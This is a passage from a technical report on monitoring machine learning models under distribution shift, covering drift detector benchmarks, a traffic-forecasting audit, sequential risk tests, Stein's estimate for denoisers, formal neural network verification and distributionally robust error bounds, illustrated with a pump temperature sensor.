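Many detectors designed for data streams monitor a classifier's errors instead of its inputs, so they need correct answers soon after each prediction. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten of them on 16 streams of tabular data. It counted the first alarm within a set period after a drift as a detection, further alarms in that period as repeats, and alarms outside it as false. Earlier benchmarks often counted repeats as false alarms or ignored them.

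They also showed that a detector's performance depends heavily on the classifier it monitors. The table shows results on one artificial stream with gradual drift. Each cell gives the average number of examples between false alarms, then the share of drifts missed.

| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Adaptive Hoeffding tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADWIN | 9,728; 40% | 6,846; 20% | 4,365; 30% |
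| CUSUM | 91,195; 60% | 70,801; 40% | 28,891; 30% |
| DDM | 238,456; 70% | 1,408; 40% | 23,130; 80% |

Iovine and colleagues compared drift detectors at their default settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page–Hinkley gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. However, DDM had the fewest false alarms with one classifier and the most with another. Across all the streams, gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift.

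*What Changed?* (2026) instead adjusted each detector until it gave no false alarms on artificial streams without drift. DDM and its variant EDDM raised alarms on such streams at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every drift on SEA, a standard artificial stream. ADWIN missed 60% of the drifts on SEA. The detectors that could be adjusted to avoid false alarms still raised alarms under a pure covariate shift. The study counts these alarms as wrong because they imply a change in the relation between input and target, but an engineer might still want them if the model's errors had risen.

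False-alarm rates measured on artificial streams may also underestimate the rates on sensor data. *CaDrift* (2026) tested three popular stream generators, including SEA, and found no dependence over time in the values to be predicted, while every variable in the study's real streams had such dependence.

### Distance and harm in traffic forecasts

Even if a detector raised no false alarms, a larger distance might not mean a less accurate model. Bishi and colleagues tested this with two frozen foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on data from 1,248 road sensors that measured speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area and vehicle counts in San Diego. Each model received 512 past readings per sensor and forecast the next 12.

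They created three shifts for each dataset: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from most of the sensors to a held-out group in one area. They measured the Wasserstein-1 distance, the KS statistic and the difference in means on the raw readings, then compared forecast errors before and after each shift. The table shows the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in mean absolute error. Distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego.

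| Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles, held-out sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area, held-out sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
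| San Diego, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego, held-out sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Errors fell under seven of the nine shifts. In every dataset, off-peak hours had the largest distance, and both models became more accurate during those hours. The largest loss of accuracy, 29% for Chronos-2 on San Diego weekends, occurred at that dataset's smallest distance. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and loss of accuracy was −0.47 for Wasserstein-1, −0.25 for KS and −0.41 for the difference in means. None of these correlations is statistically significant, and nine shifts are too few to rule out a weak positive relation.

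Bishi and colleagues attribute the result mainly to instance normalisation. Both models are affine equivariant, so a change of level can increase the distance without limit while the forecast error stays the same. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because measuring Wasserstein-1 and KS on normalised windows didn't help either.

Another reason is that these distances are symmetric, while the change in error is not. Off-peak traffic is easier to forecast than peak traffic. If the reference had been off-peak hours in San Diego, the same distance of 142.2 would have accompanied a 51% increase in Chronos-2's error. The negative correlations therefore depend partly on which regime served as the reference. In one check, Bishi and colleagues allowed for difficulty by measuring each model's accuracy relative to a historical average for the same conditions. The correlation was then close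 to zero (0.02), but San Diego weekends still showed the largest loss in relative accuracy.

That loss was concentrated on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% higher than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. This is probably because the model's window covers 128 hours, so it contains hardly any weekend traffic on a Saturday but includes the day before on a Sunday. The estimates of weekend loss are uncertain because the test period contained few weekends. Resampling whole days gave a range of 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% for TimesFM.

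### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

On San Diego weekends, the historical average had an error of 21.57 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.82 for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2. Bishi and colleagues predicted that test-time adaptation would remove at least 10% of Chronos-2's weekend loss. Adaptation had helped on weekdays, but it raised the weekend error to 27.80. Shortening the context window to 48 hours changed little, and shortening it to 24 hours made both models much worse.

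Graph WaveNet, a conventional traffic network, performed far better on weekends when its training data included them. Its weekend error was 15.60 when trained only on weekends, 15.35 when trained on an equally large random sample of all days, and 29.27 when trained on the same amount of weekday data alone. The lack of weekend data therefore mattered more than the amount of data.

The best fix for the frozen models was a router that uses the timestamp to choose a forecaster. On separate validation data, Chronos-2 was best on weekdays and the historical average was best on weekends, so the router used each on those days. Its error over the whole test period was 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone. Graph WaveNet, trained on all days, had a lower error of 18.50. The router needs past outcomes from every regime, and timestamps don't identify unannounced changes such as a faulty sensor.

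The audit covers only traffic data and two models, and both models may have seen some of these data in pretraining. The result for held-out sensors in San Diego also changed sign when Bishi and colleagues grouped the sensors differently. They leave open whether a distance designed for the forecasting task would predict harm.

### An earlier positive correlation

Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, had reported correlations above 0.60 between distance and forecast loss. They took 30 datasets, scaled each to values between 0 and 1, and drew 20,000 windows of 48 steps from each. They then summarised every dataset by the mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ of its windows. The squared distance between datasets X and Y is

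‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2√(Σ_X Σ_Y))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The covariances describe how values at different steps vary together, so this distance reflects some of the order in time that the traffic audit's measures ignore.

The two results don't contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues compared different datasets, such as road traffic and electricity use, while Bishi and colleagues compared regimes within one. The models in the earlier study also had no broad pretraining, since each copy of Lag-Llama or PatchTST trained from scratch on a single dataset. The figure of 0.60 comes from two example training datasets, and at least one other, on Uber pickups, gave a negative correlation. The study correlates distance with the loss itself, so some of the relation may exist because certain datasets are harder for any model. The distance may help in choosing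 a training dataset, but the evidence for using it as an alarm in a running system is weak.

### Testing for a rise in the loss

If correct answers do arrive, even late, engineers can test whether the model's loss has risen and ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a sequential test for this:

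1. Choose a tolerated increase in the average loss, ε.
2. From n labelled examples of the old conditions, compute an upper bound U on the old average loss.
3. After each new outcome, compute a lower bound L on the average loss in service. The bound must hold at all times at once with high probability.
4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss has to be bounded, because a rare, enormous error could otherwise change the average without any warning in the data. Squared temperature error has no upper limit, so the pump's engineers could instead count how often outcomes fall outside their 90% intervals.

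Suppose 10% of 1,000 past outcomes missed. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln 40 / 2,000), or 0.043, so U, the upper bound on the past miss rate, is 0.143. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm sounds once L, the lower bound on the new miss rate, exceeds 0.193. If the spread of the errors doubles, 41% of outcomes miss. With Hoeffding's inequality, it then takes about 39 new outcomes to bring L above 0.193 for a single check at a fixed time, and more for a bound that holds at all times. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses, which give earlier alarms.

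Their test allows the new distribution to keep changing, but in that case it tracks the average loss since monitoring began. If the miss rate were 10% over a year of 8,760 hourly outcomes and then rose to 41%, the average would take 156 days to exceed 0.193. As a remedy, they describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This limits how often false alarms occur on average, but not the probability of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shifts as a change-detection problem, and its method detects larger increases in loss sooner.

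The experiments used simulated data and images. Shifting handwritten digits within the image was the only one of three distortions that consistently harmed the classifier. On colour photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog reliably reduced the coverage of the prediction sets. Applying the test to forecasts requires care because it assumes independent outcomes. Day-ahead forecasts made an hour apart are affected by most of the same unexpected events, so their errors are strongly dependent.

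*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of correct answers needed. A second model supplies artificial labels for the unlabelled data, and a few true labels correct its bias. Suppose the artificial labels imply that a fault classifier is wrong on 8% of 1,000 unlabelled windows. On 50 labelled windows, they imply an error rate of 6%, but the true rate is 14%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (14 − 6) = 16%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the second model is, but an inaccurate model makes it less precise. The paper's test cases include restoring distorted radio signals, a task close to denoising.

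### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Estimating error without new labels requires assuming that some relation from the old data still holds. One option is to use the model's own confidence. If a forecaster outputs a variance with each forecast, the average variance estimates its mean squared error. For a classifier, the average probability of the predicted class estimates its accuracy. Both estimates are right only if the model is still calibrated on the new data. If the spread of the pump's forecast errors doubles without any sign in the input windows, the estimate stays at 4 °C² while the true error is 16 °C². Zhang and colleagues point out that monitoring methods without labels rely on such calibration assumptions, which are difficult to check.

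A variant for classifiers sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those examples. If the classifier was 90% accurate, 90% of the old examples lie above the threshold. The share of new examples above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy on the new data. This corrects constant overconfidence but still assumes that the relation between confidence and accuracy hasn't changed.

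Agreement between models is the other option. If two forecasters f and g predict the same outcome y, then

E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − y)²] + E[(g − y)²] − 2 E[(f − y)(g − y)]

Engineers can compute the mean squared difference between two forecasters' predictions without knowing the outcomes. If both forecasters have mean squared error v and no average bias, and their errors have correlation ρ, this difference equals 2v(1 − ρ). Engineers can measure ρ on old data and solve for v.

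Suppose the outcome's own noise has a variance of 4 and each forecaster adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Then v is 5, ρ is 0.8 and the mean squared disagreement is 2, so the estimate is 2/(2 × 0.2) = 5, which is correct. If the training data later become a poor guide and the variance of each forecaster's own error grows to 3, the disagreement rises to 6 and the estimate to 15, although the true error is 7. If instead the variance of the outcome's noise grows to 16, the disagreement and the estimate don't change, but the true error rises to 17.

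Bishi and colleagues cite published comparisons, mostly on images and tabular data, in which estimates from a model's behaviour, such as its confidence, predicted accuracy in some cases where distances failed. For forecasting models, Bishi and colleagues suggest monitoring the width of the predicted quantiles, but they did not test this. Among signal tasks, the spectroscopy experiments by Klein and colleagues are discouraging because disagreement between denoisers did not reveal the shift under strong noise.

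### Stein's estimate for denoisers

Denoising has an advantage here, because the input is itself a noisy copy of the correct answer. Stein's unbiased risk estimate uses this to calculate the expected error without the clean signal. Let y = x + n, where n is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ², and let f(y) be the denoiser's output. Since x = y − n, the squared error is

(f(y) − x)² = (f(y) − y)² + 2n(f(y) − y) + n²

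Only the first term is measurable directly, but the expected values of the others follow from the noise distribution. The last is σ², and E[n · y] is also σ². For E[n · f(y)], note that the Gaussian density p satisfies n · p(n) = −σ² p′(n). Integration by parts then gives

∫ n f(x + n) p(n) dn = σ² ∫ f′(x + n) p(n) dn

so E[n · f(y)] = σ² E[f′(y)]. Putting the terms together,

E[(f(y) − x)²] = E[(f(y) − y)² + 2σ² f′(y)] − σ²

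The right-hand side depends only on the readings, the denoiser and σ². The pump's linear denoiser has a gain of 0.8, so f′ is 0.8 and f(y) − y is −0.2(y − 60). The estimate is therefore 0.04 times the mean squared distance of the readings from 60 °C, plus 0.6σ². If the signal and noise variances are both 4, the mean squared distance is 8 and the estimate is 0.04 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.72, which is the correct error. If engineers wrongly assume that the noise variance is still 1, the estimate is 0.32 + 0.6 = 0.92, only slightly above the original 0.80.

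| Conditions in service | True error | Estimate assuming noise variance 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Signal variance 16 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Bearing 10 °C hotter | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Noise variance 4 | 2.72 | 0.92 |
| Thermometer reads 10 °C too high | 64.80 | 4.80 |

The estimate is correct after any change in the signal, because the derivation makes no assumption about x, but it fails when the noise changes. Engineers can update σ² from the differences between neighbouring readings, but this counts some of the signal's movement as noise. If the true temperature has a variance of 4 and an hour-to-hour correlation of 0.9, the noise variance is estimated as 4.4 instead of 4, and the error estimate is 2.96 instead of 2.72. Updating σ² this way does not help with the miscalibrated thermometer, because a constant offset is not noise with mean zero and cancels out of the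 differences.

For a neural network that cleans a window of N readings, the squared difference is summed over the window, f′ is replaced by the sum of each output's sensitivity to its own input, and the final term is Nσ². Engineers can approximate the sum of sensitivities by adding a tiny random disturbance to the window and running the network a second time. This form also assumes that the noise is independent from one reading to the next, so interference that lasts several readings requires a version with the full noise covariance.

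## Formal verification and its limits

Formal verification can take place before deployment and, unlike drift detectors and error estimates, needs no data from the new conditions. A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set of inputs X and a property of the output, and tries to prove that f(x) has the property for every x in X. Testing can't prove this, because X usually contains infinitely many inputs. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output lacks the property) or stop without an answer.

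### Bounds for a small forecaster

Suppose a tiny forecaster receives the pump's last two hourly readings, x₁ and x₂, in degrees above the usual 60 °C. Its forecast for the next hour is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

which is simply the lower of the two readings. The readings are 1 and 2, each uncertain by 0.1, so X is a small square around the point (1, 2). The plant's engineers want a proof that the forecast stays between 0.8 and 1.2.

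The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

1. x₂ − x₁ lies between 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8 and 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2.
2. Both ends are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The forecast lies between 1.9 − 1.2 = 0.7 and 2.1 − 0.8 = 1.3.

These bounds are valid but too wide to prove the property. The value 0.7 requires x₂ to be 1.9 in one part of the formula and 2.1 in another.

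Linear bounds avoid this mistake by expressing each intermediate value in terms of the inputs. Since x₂ − x₁ is positive on X, the ReLU's output is x₂ − x₁. The forecast is therefore x₂ − (x₂ − x₁) = x₁, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This range is exact and proves the property.

If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the linear bounds become approximate. Suppose each reading is uncertain by 1 instead of 0.1. Then z = x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 3, and on that range ReLU(z) is at least z and at most 0.75z + 0.75. Substituting these bounds gives a forecast between 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 0.75 and x₁, and therefore between −0.5 and 2.

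Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x₂ is at least x₁, the forecast is x₁, which lies between 0 and 2. Otherwise it is x₂, which lies between 1 and 2. The exact range is therefore 0 to 2. In a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each branch and splits only the branches whose bounds are inconclusive.

| Method | Readings uncertain by 0.1 | Readings uncertain by 1 |
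| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | 0.7 to 1.3 | −2 to 3 |
| Linear bounds | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.5 to 2 |
| Branch-and-bound | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 2 |

Other verifiers compute a reachable set, which contains every output that X can produce. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a tool that represents such sets as "stars". A star has a centre c, directions v₁ … vₘ and linear limits on how far a point can move along each direction:

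x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Pα ≤ q

For the original square, the centre c is (1, 2), the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each α lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The layers transform the centre and the directions but do not change the α values. α₂ cancels, so the output is 1 + α₁, which again ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, an exact method splits the star in two, while an approximate method keeps a single, slightly larger star.

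If both readings rise by 5, to 6 and 7, they lie outside X, so the proof no longer applies. The forecast is still easy to calculate here, and it also rises by 5, to 6. That may be a good forecast if the bearing is hotter, but it is a bad one if the thermometer reads 5 °C too high.

### Why proofs are expensive

With 50 ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign, splitting on each could produce about a quadrillion cases. No known algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, presents the proof, which turns a famous logic problem into a network. The problem, 3SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

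1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. A network that adds up k such expressions outputs k exactly when the assignment satisfies all k clauses. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network also outputs ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) − 0.5 for each variable, which is zero only if a is 0 or 1.

Deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output is NP-hard, because an algorithm that could always do it quickly would also solve 3SAT quickly. Without ReLUs or other nonlinear steps, the same question becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. For networks that also use the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic version of the ReLU, Bollig links the general problem to an open question in logic, so nobody knows whether any algorithm can settle every case.

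NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. One benchmark in the latest verification competition consists of 100 logic formulas turned into networks, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same step to each new reading, add another difficulty: each step inherits the slack in the previous step's bounds. The small forecaster becomes recurrent if it replaces x₁ with its own last output h:

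new h = x − ReLU(x − h)

It then tracks the lowest value so far. Suppose h starts at 1 and every later reading is 2, with an uncertainty of ±0.1 on each value. The exact range of h stays at 0.9 to 1.1. Interval bounds give 0.7 to 1.3 after one step, 0.5 to 1.5 after two and −3.9 to 2.1 after a day. Linear bounds remain exact here because x − h is always positive. In a real network, any ReLU whose input can have either sign loosens the linear bounds at each step.

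A fixed context window at least keeps the number of steps finite. Bollig also covers recurrent networks that read sequences of any length, for which even whether the network accepts at least one sequence is undecidable.

Transformers combine readings by attention, which multiplies pairs of input-dependent values and turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax. Both operations are hard to bound tightly with linear functions. If two factors can each range from 0 to 2, the tightest linear bounds allow a product anywhere from 0 to 2 when both factors are 1.

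Softmax weights always add up to 1, but bounding each weight separately discards this constraint. Suppose an attention layer takes a weighted average of two readings, both exactly 60 °C, and each score can range from −1 to 1. The output must be 60 °C, but interval bounds let each weight vary independently between 0.12 and 0.88, which gives an output range of 14 to 106 °C.

### What current tools can verify

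*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compares 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems and 91% of the rest.

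| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining life from sensor data | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

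Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The generators have only five inputs, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The winner left 77 of the transformer problems unsolved, even though the transformers have only two or three layers and each pixel value may change by only one level out of 255. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the easiest cases.

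Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result calls for caution because the designers had also removed most cases with counterexamples, leaving few that could reveal a wrongly reported proof. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results. Vibecheck, which researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none. A long-term goal of the competition is to make verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check.

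The sensor networks in the table are the closest to this report's subject. The aerospace company Collins supplied three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from measurements taken during flight. Its benchmark contains three kinds of property:

- **Robustness.** Between 2 and 16 input values change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity.** Inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%.
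- **Expected range.** If certain inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must also lie in a given range.

Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. These totals combine the three kinds of property, so they don't show how often the networks passed the tests with one-directional shifts. Tumlin and colleagues also report results for 62 Collins problems, but with 10 proofs, 47 violations and 5 unknown. A script with an adjustable random seed generates the properties, so the two tests may have used different properties.

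NNV3, released in September 2026, also accepts time series of varying length, within a fixed limit. This matters when some machines have longer histories than others, but the evaluation contains no results for variable-length inputs. The tool doesn't yet support attention, so it can't verify transformer-based forecasters such as PatchTST. It also doesn't yet support autoregressive models, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs.

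For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode based on conformal prediction. In a test on an object detector, it used 9,230 samples per property. With 99.9% confidence, the resulting set contains the detector's outputs for at least 99.9% of new inputs from the sampling distribution. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every input, and it does not cover inputs from a different distribution.

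Rounding may also prevent a proof from holding for a deployed network, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic. NNV3 can treat rounding of the stored parameters as an additional source of uncertainty. When the parameters in one layer of a digit classifier could be off by 0.2% of their range, NNV3 proved that the classification would not change for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It doesn't yet model rounding in the network's calculations.

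### Choosing a property worth proving

Even a perfect verifier needs someone to state what correct behaviour is. Bollig points out that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. Forecasting and denoising networks have the same problem, since nobody knows their correct outputs in advance. Researchers therefore often prove an easier property, for example that small input changes cause only small output changes.

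A model can be proven stable and still be wrong. A forecaster that always predicts 60 °C passes every stability test, whatever happens to the bearing. In a more realistic case, when the pump's denoiser has a gain of 0.8, changing a reading by 0.1 °C changes the estimate by 0.08 °C at any temperature. But if the thermometer reads 10 °C too high, the estimate is still 8 °C too high. Iagaru and colleagues proved that, in signal reconstruction, too much stability causes some decoders to add false details.

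The usual input set also describes an ageing sensor poorly. It lets each reading vary independently by a small amount, while an ageing thermometer shifts all readings in the same direction, perhaps by several degrees. Enlarging the set doesn't solve this. If each of 24 hourly readings can vary by 3 °C in either direction, the set includes a day on which the temperature jumps up and down by 6 °C every hour. A good forecaster should change its forecast in response to such swings, so a stability property could fail for reasons unrelated to ageing.

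Training a network to stay stable over a larger set can also reduce its ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list two image classifiers of the same design. The one trained for pixel changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 classified 84% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 57% for the one trained for changes of up to 8 levels.

### Physical drift as an input set

Engineers can instead describe the drift they expect. A thermometer with a constant offset b and a gain error g reads a true value x as (1 + g)x + b, so only b and g are uncertain, however long the window. A star set can represent this drift with the true window as its centre and two directions: the same window, scaled by g, and a vector of ones, scaled by b. A third direction, with the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, can represent an offset that grows steadily within the window. If a verifier accepts only a range for each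 input, engineers can make b and g the inputs and add a linear layer in front of the network to turn them into readings.

For the small forecaster, let the true values be 1 and 2, with b between 0 and 5 and g between −0.1 and 0.1. The second reading is always higher than the first, so the forecast is 1 + g + b, compared with 1 for a perfect thermometer. A verifier can therefore prove that this drift never moves the forecast by more than 5.1 °C, and can refute any tighter limit. The set includes the readings 6 and 7, which the original proof did not cover. The new proof covers every offset and gain in these ranges, whereas tests with injected faults try only some of them.

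The competition includes some shifts of this general type. The one-directional changes in the Collins benchmark are the closest to sensor drift. Another benchmark tests a digit classifier on images sheared by a second network. The winner solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8, but the proofs cover only distortions that the second network can produce. A third benchmark uses a physical model of a moving camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties and refuted 6, but the movements are tiny, for example one hundredth of a millimetre.

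Simulation also allows a direct statement of a denoiser's accuracy. The verifier can treat both the true signal x and the noise n as uncertain inputs and bound the difference between f(x + n) and x. For the pump's denoiser, that difference is

−0.2(x − 60) + 0.8n

If the true temperature lies between 54 and 66 °C and the noise never exceeds 3 °C, the error is at most 3.6 °C. Extending the temperature range to 75 °C raises this bound to 5.4 °C. Both bounds are much larger than the typical error of 0.9 °C under training conditions because they cover the worst combination of temperature and noise, however rare. Bounding the average error over a range of distributions requires other methods.

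Concept drift is harder to include because it can occur without changing the inputs. After the crew fits a stronger cooling fan, the network still gives the same output for each window, so every proof about it remains true, but its forecasts are now too high. To cover this case, engineers would have to anticipate the change and include the fan's effect on the outcome in the property.

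## Bounds on error over a range of shifted distributions

Formal verification puts an upper bound on the largest error over a set of inputs, but users often care more about the average error. A distributional bound is an upper bound on the average loss that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution.

### The Wasserstein bound

The Wasserstein-1 distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the training distribution P into a new distribution Q. Any way of moving it pairs old examples z with new ones z′. Suppose the loss ℓ is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

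E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = E[ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z)] ≤ L · E[distance(z, z′)]

The left side is the same for every pairing, so we can choose the one with the smallest average distance:

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + L · W₁(P, Q)

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) gives the bound in this form. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), the bound is exact for the set of all distributions within a given distance if the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate far from the data.

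Squared error has no such constant, because it gets steeper as the error grows. Moving 1% of outcomes by 100 °C gives an average distance of 1 °C but adds about 100 to the mean squared error. Moving 0.01% of them by 10,000 °C gives the same average distance but adds about 10,000. The bound therefore requires absolute error or a capped loss. A related distance, Wasserstein-2, averages squared distances and gives a bound on the root mean squared error.

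Finding L for a network is also hard. The small forecaster in the previous section outputs the lower of two readings, so changing one reading by 1 °C moves the forecast by at most 1 °C. Adding up the slopes layer by layer gives a limit of 2 °C, because the later reading enters the formula twice. In a deep network, this overestimate multiplies from layer to layer. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a certified limit on the slope, but users still have to assume how far the distribution will move.

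### The chi-squared bound

Divergences compare how probable each outcome is before and after the shift, and ignore how far apart outcomes lie. If p and q are the old and new probabilities, the chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E_P[(q/p − 1)²]

Let m and V be the mean and variance of the loss under P. Since q/p − 1 averages to zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_Q[ℓ] − m = E_P[(q/p − 1)(ℓ − m)] ≤ √(χ² · V)

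With a mean loss of 1, a variance of 4 and a divergence of 0.25, the new mean loss is at most 1 + √(0.25 × 4) = 2. If losses are never negative, a distribution reaches this limit by multiplying the probability of each example by 1 + 0.25(ℓ − 1), where ℓ is the example's loss. Examples with a loss of 5 become twice as common, and those with no loss become 25% less common. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same reweighting towards high losses for a family of divergences when the shift is small.

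The chi-squared bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss, so it works for any model. But it covers only shifts that make old examples more or less common. If the new data contain something that could not have occurred in training, the divergence is infinite. The divergence also grows quickly for ordinary shifts. Moving a Gaussian by k standard deviations gives a divergence of exp(k²) − 1, which is 1.7 for one standard deviation and about 70 billion for the bearing's 10 °C jump. If the Gaussian's standard deviation grows by a factor of √2 or more, the divergence is infinite.

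### Why a valid bound can be useless

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next temperature y will equal the last one, x, and the loss is |y − x|. If the whole series moves up by b, both values rise by b and the loss doesn't change. If we measure distance as the change in x plus the change in y, the series has moved by 2b and the Lipschitz constant L is 1. The Wasserstein bound therefore allows the loss to rise by 2b, which is 20 °C for the bearing's jump.

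The bound is mathematically correct. It has to cover every distribution at this distance, including one that leaves x unchanged and moves every y farther from x by 2b, which raises the loss by 2b.

Measuring distance on the difference y − x is better, since the loss depends only on that difference. A change of level then has a distance of zero. Instance normalisation allows a similar choice for other forecasters, though the loss has to be in normalised units if the scale changes too. The engineer must still choose a radius, and the distance depends on the outcomes as well as the inputs.

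### Certificates for large networks

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, computed divergence bounds for full-sized image and text classifiers. They used the Hellinger distance H, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a model with an old error rate e, and with a = 1 − H², their bound simplifies to

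new error rate ≤ [a√e + √((1 − a²)(1 − e))]²

as long as a² is at least e. We can compare it with the truth for the pump's 90% prediction intervals by counting each miss as an error. The forecast errors are Gaussian, and we use the exact distances, which an engineer wouldn't know.

| Change in the forecast errors | True miss rate | Chi-squared bound | Hellinger bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
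| Mean moved by half a standard deviation | 14% | 26% | 29% |
| Mean moved by one standard deviation | 26% | 49% | 53% |
| Spread doubled | 41% | no limit | 50% |

Weber and colleagues obtained error bounds below 100% for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for models as large as EfficientNet-B7 and BERT. On two smaller datasets, they also sampled 100,000 changes in how common each class was. The bounds stayed clearly above the measured errors.

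The gap nearly vanished in a test with coloured digits, but that test was designed to be close to the worst case. The classifier relied on colour, and the new data swapped the colours. If a classifier is always right on the old data and always wrong on the new data, its error rate on a mixture with 20% new data is 20%, which is exactly what the formula gives.

On a small artificial problem, two Wasserstein certificates became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger bound hardly depended on network size. Weber and colleagues say that estimating the Hellinger distance from real data is largely an open problem, so the certificates bound the error under an assumed shift but do not measure how large the shift is.

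### The domain-adaptation bound

A different bound replaces the assumed radius with a distance that engineers can estimate from unlabelled data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers with two classes. For every classifier h in a class H, with high probability,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½ d + sampling term + λ

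- **Old error.** This is h's error rate on the training distribution.
- **Divergence d.** Take two classifiers from H and compare how often they disagree on old and on new inputs. The largest such difference over all pairs, doubled, is d. It ignores shifts that no pair in H can reveal.
- **Sampling term.** This covers the error in estimating d from m unlabelled inputs of each kind. It is 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m), where δ is the allowed probability of failure and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way.
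- **Ideal joint error λ.** This is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in H achieves.

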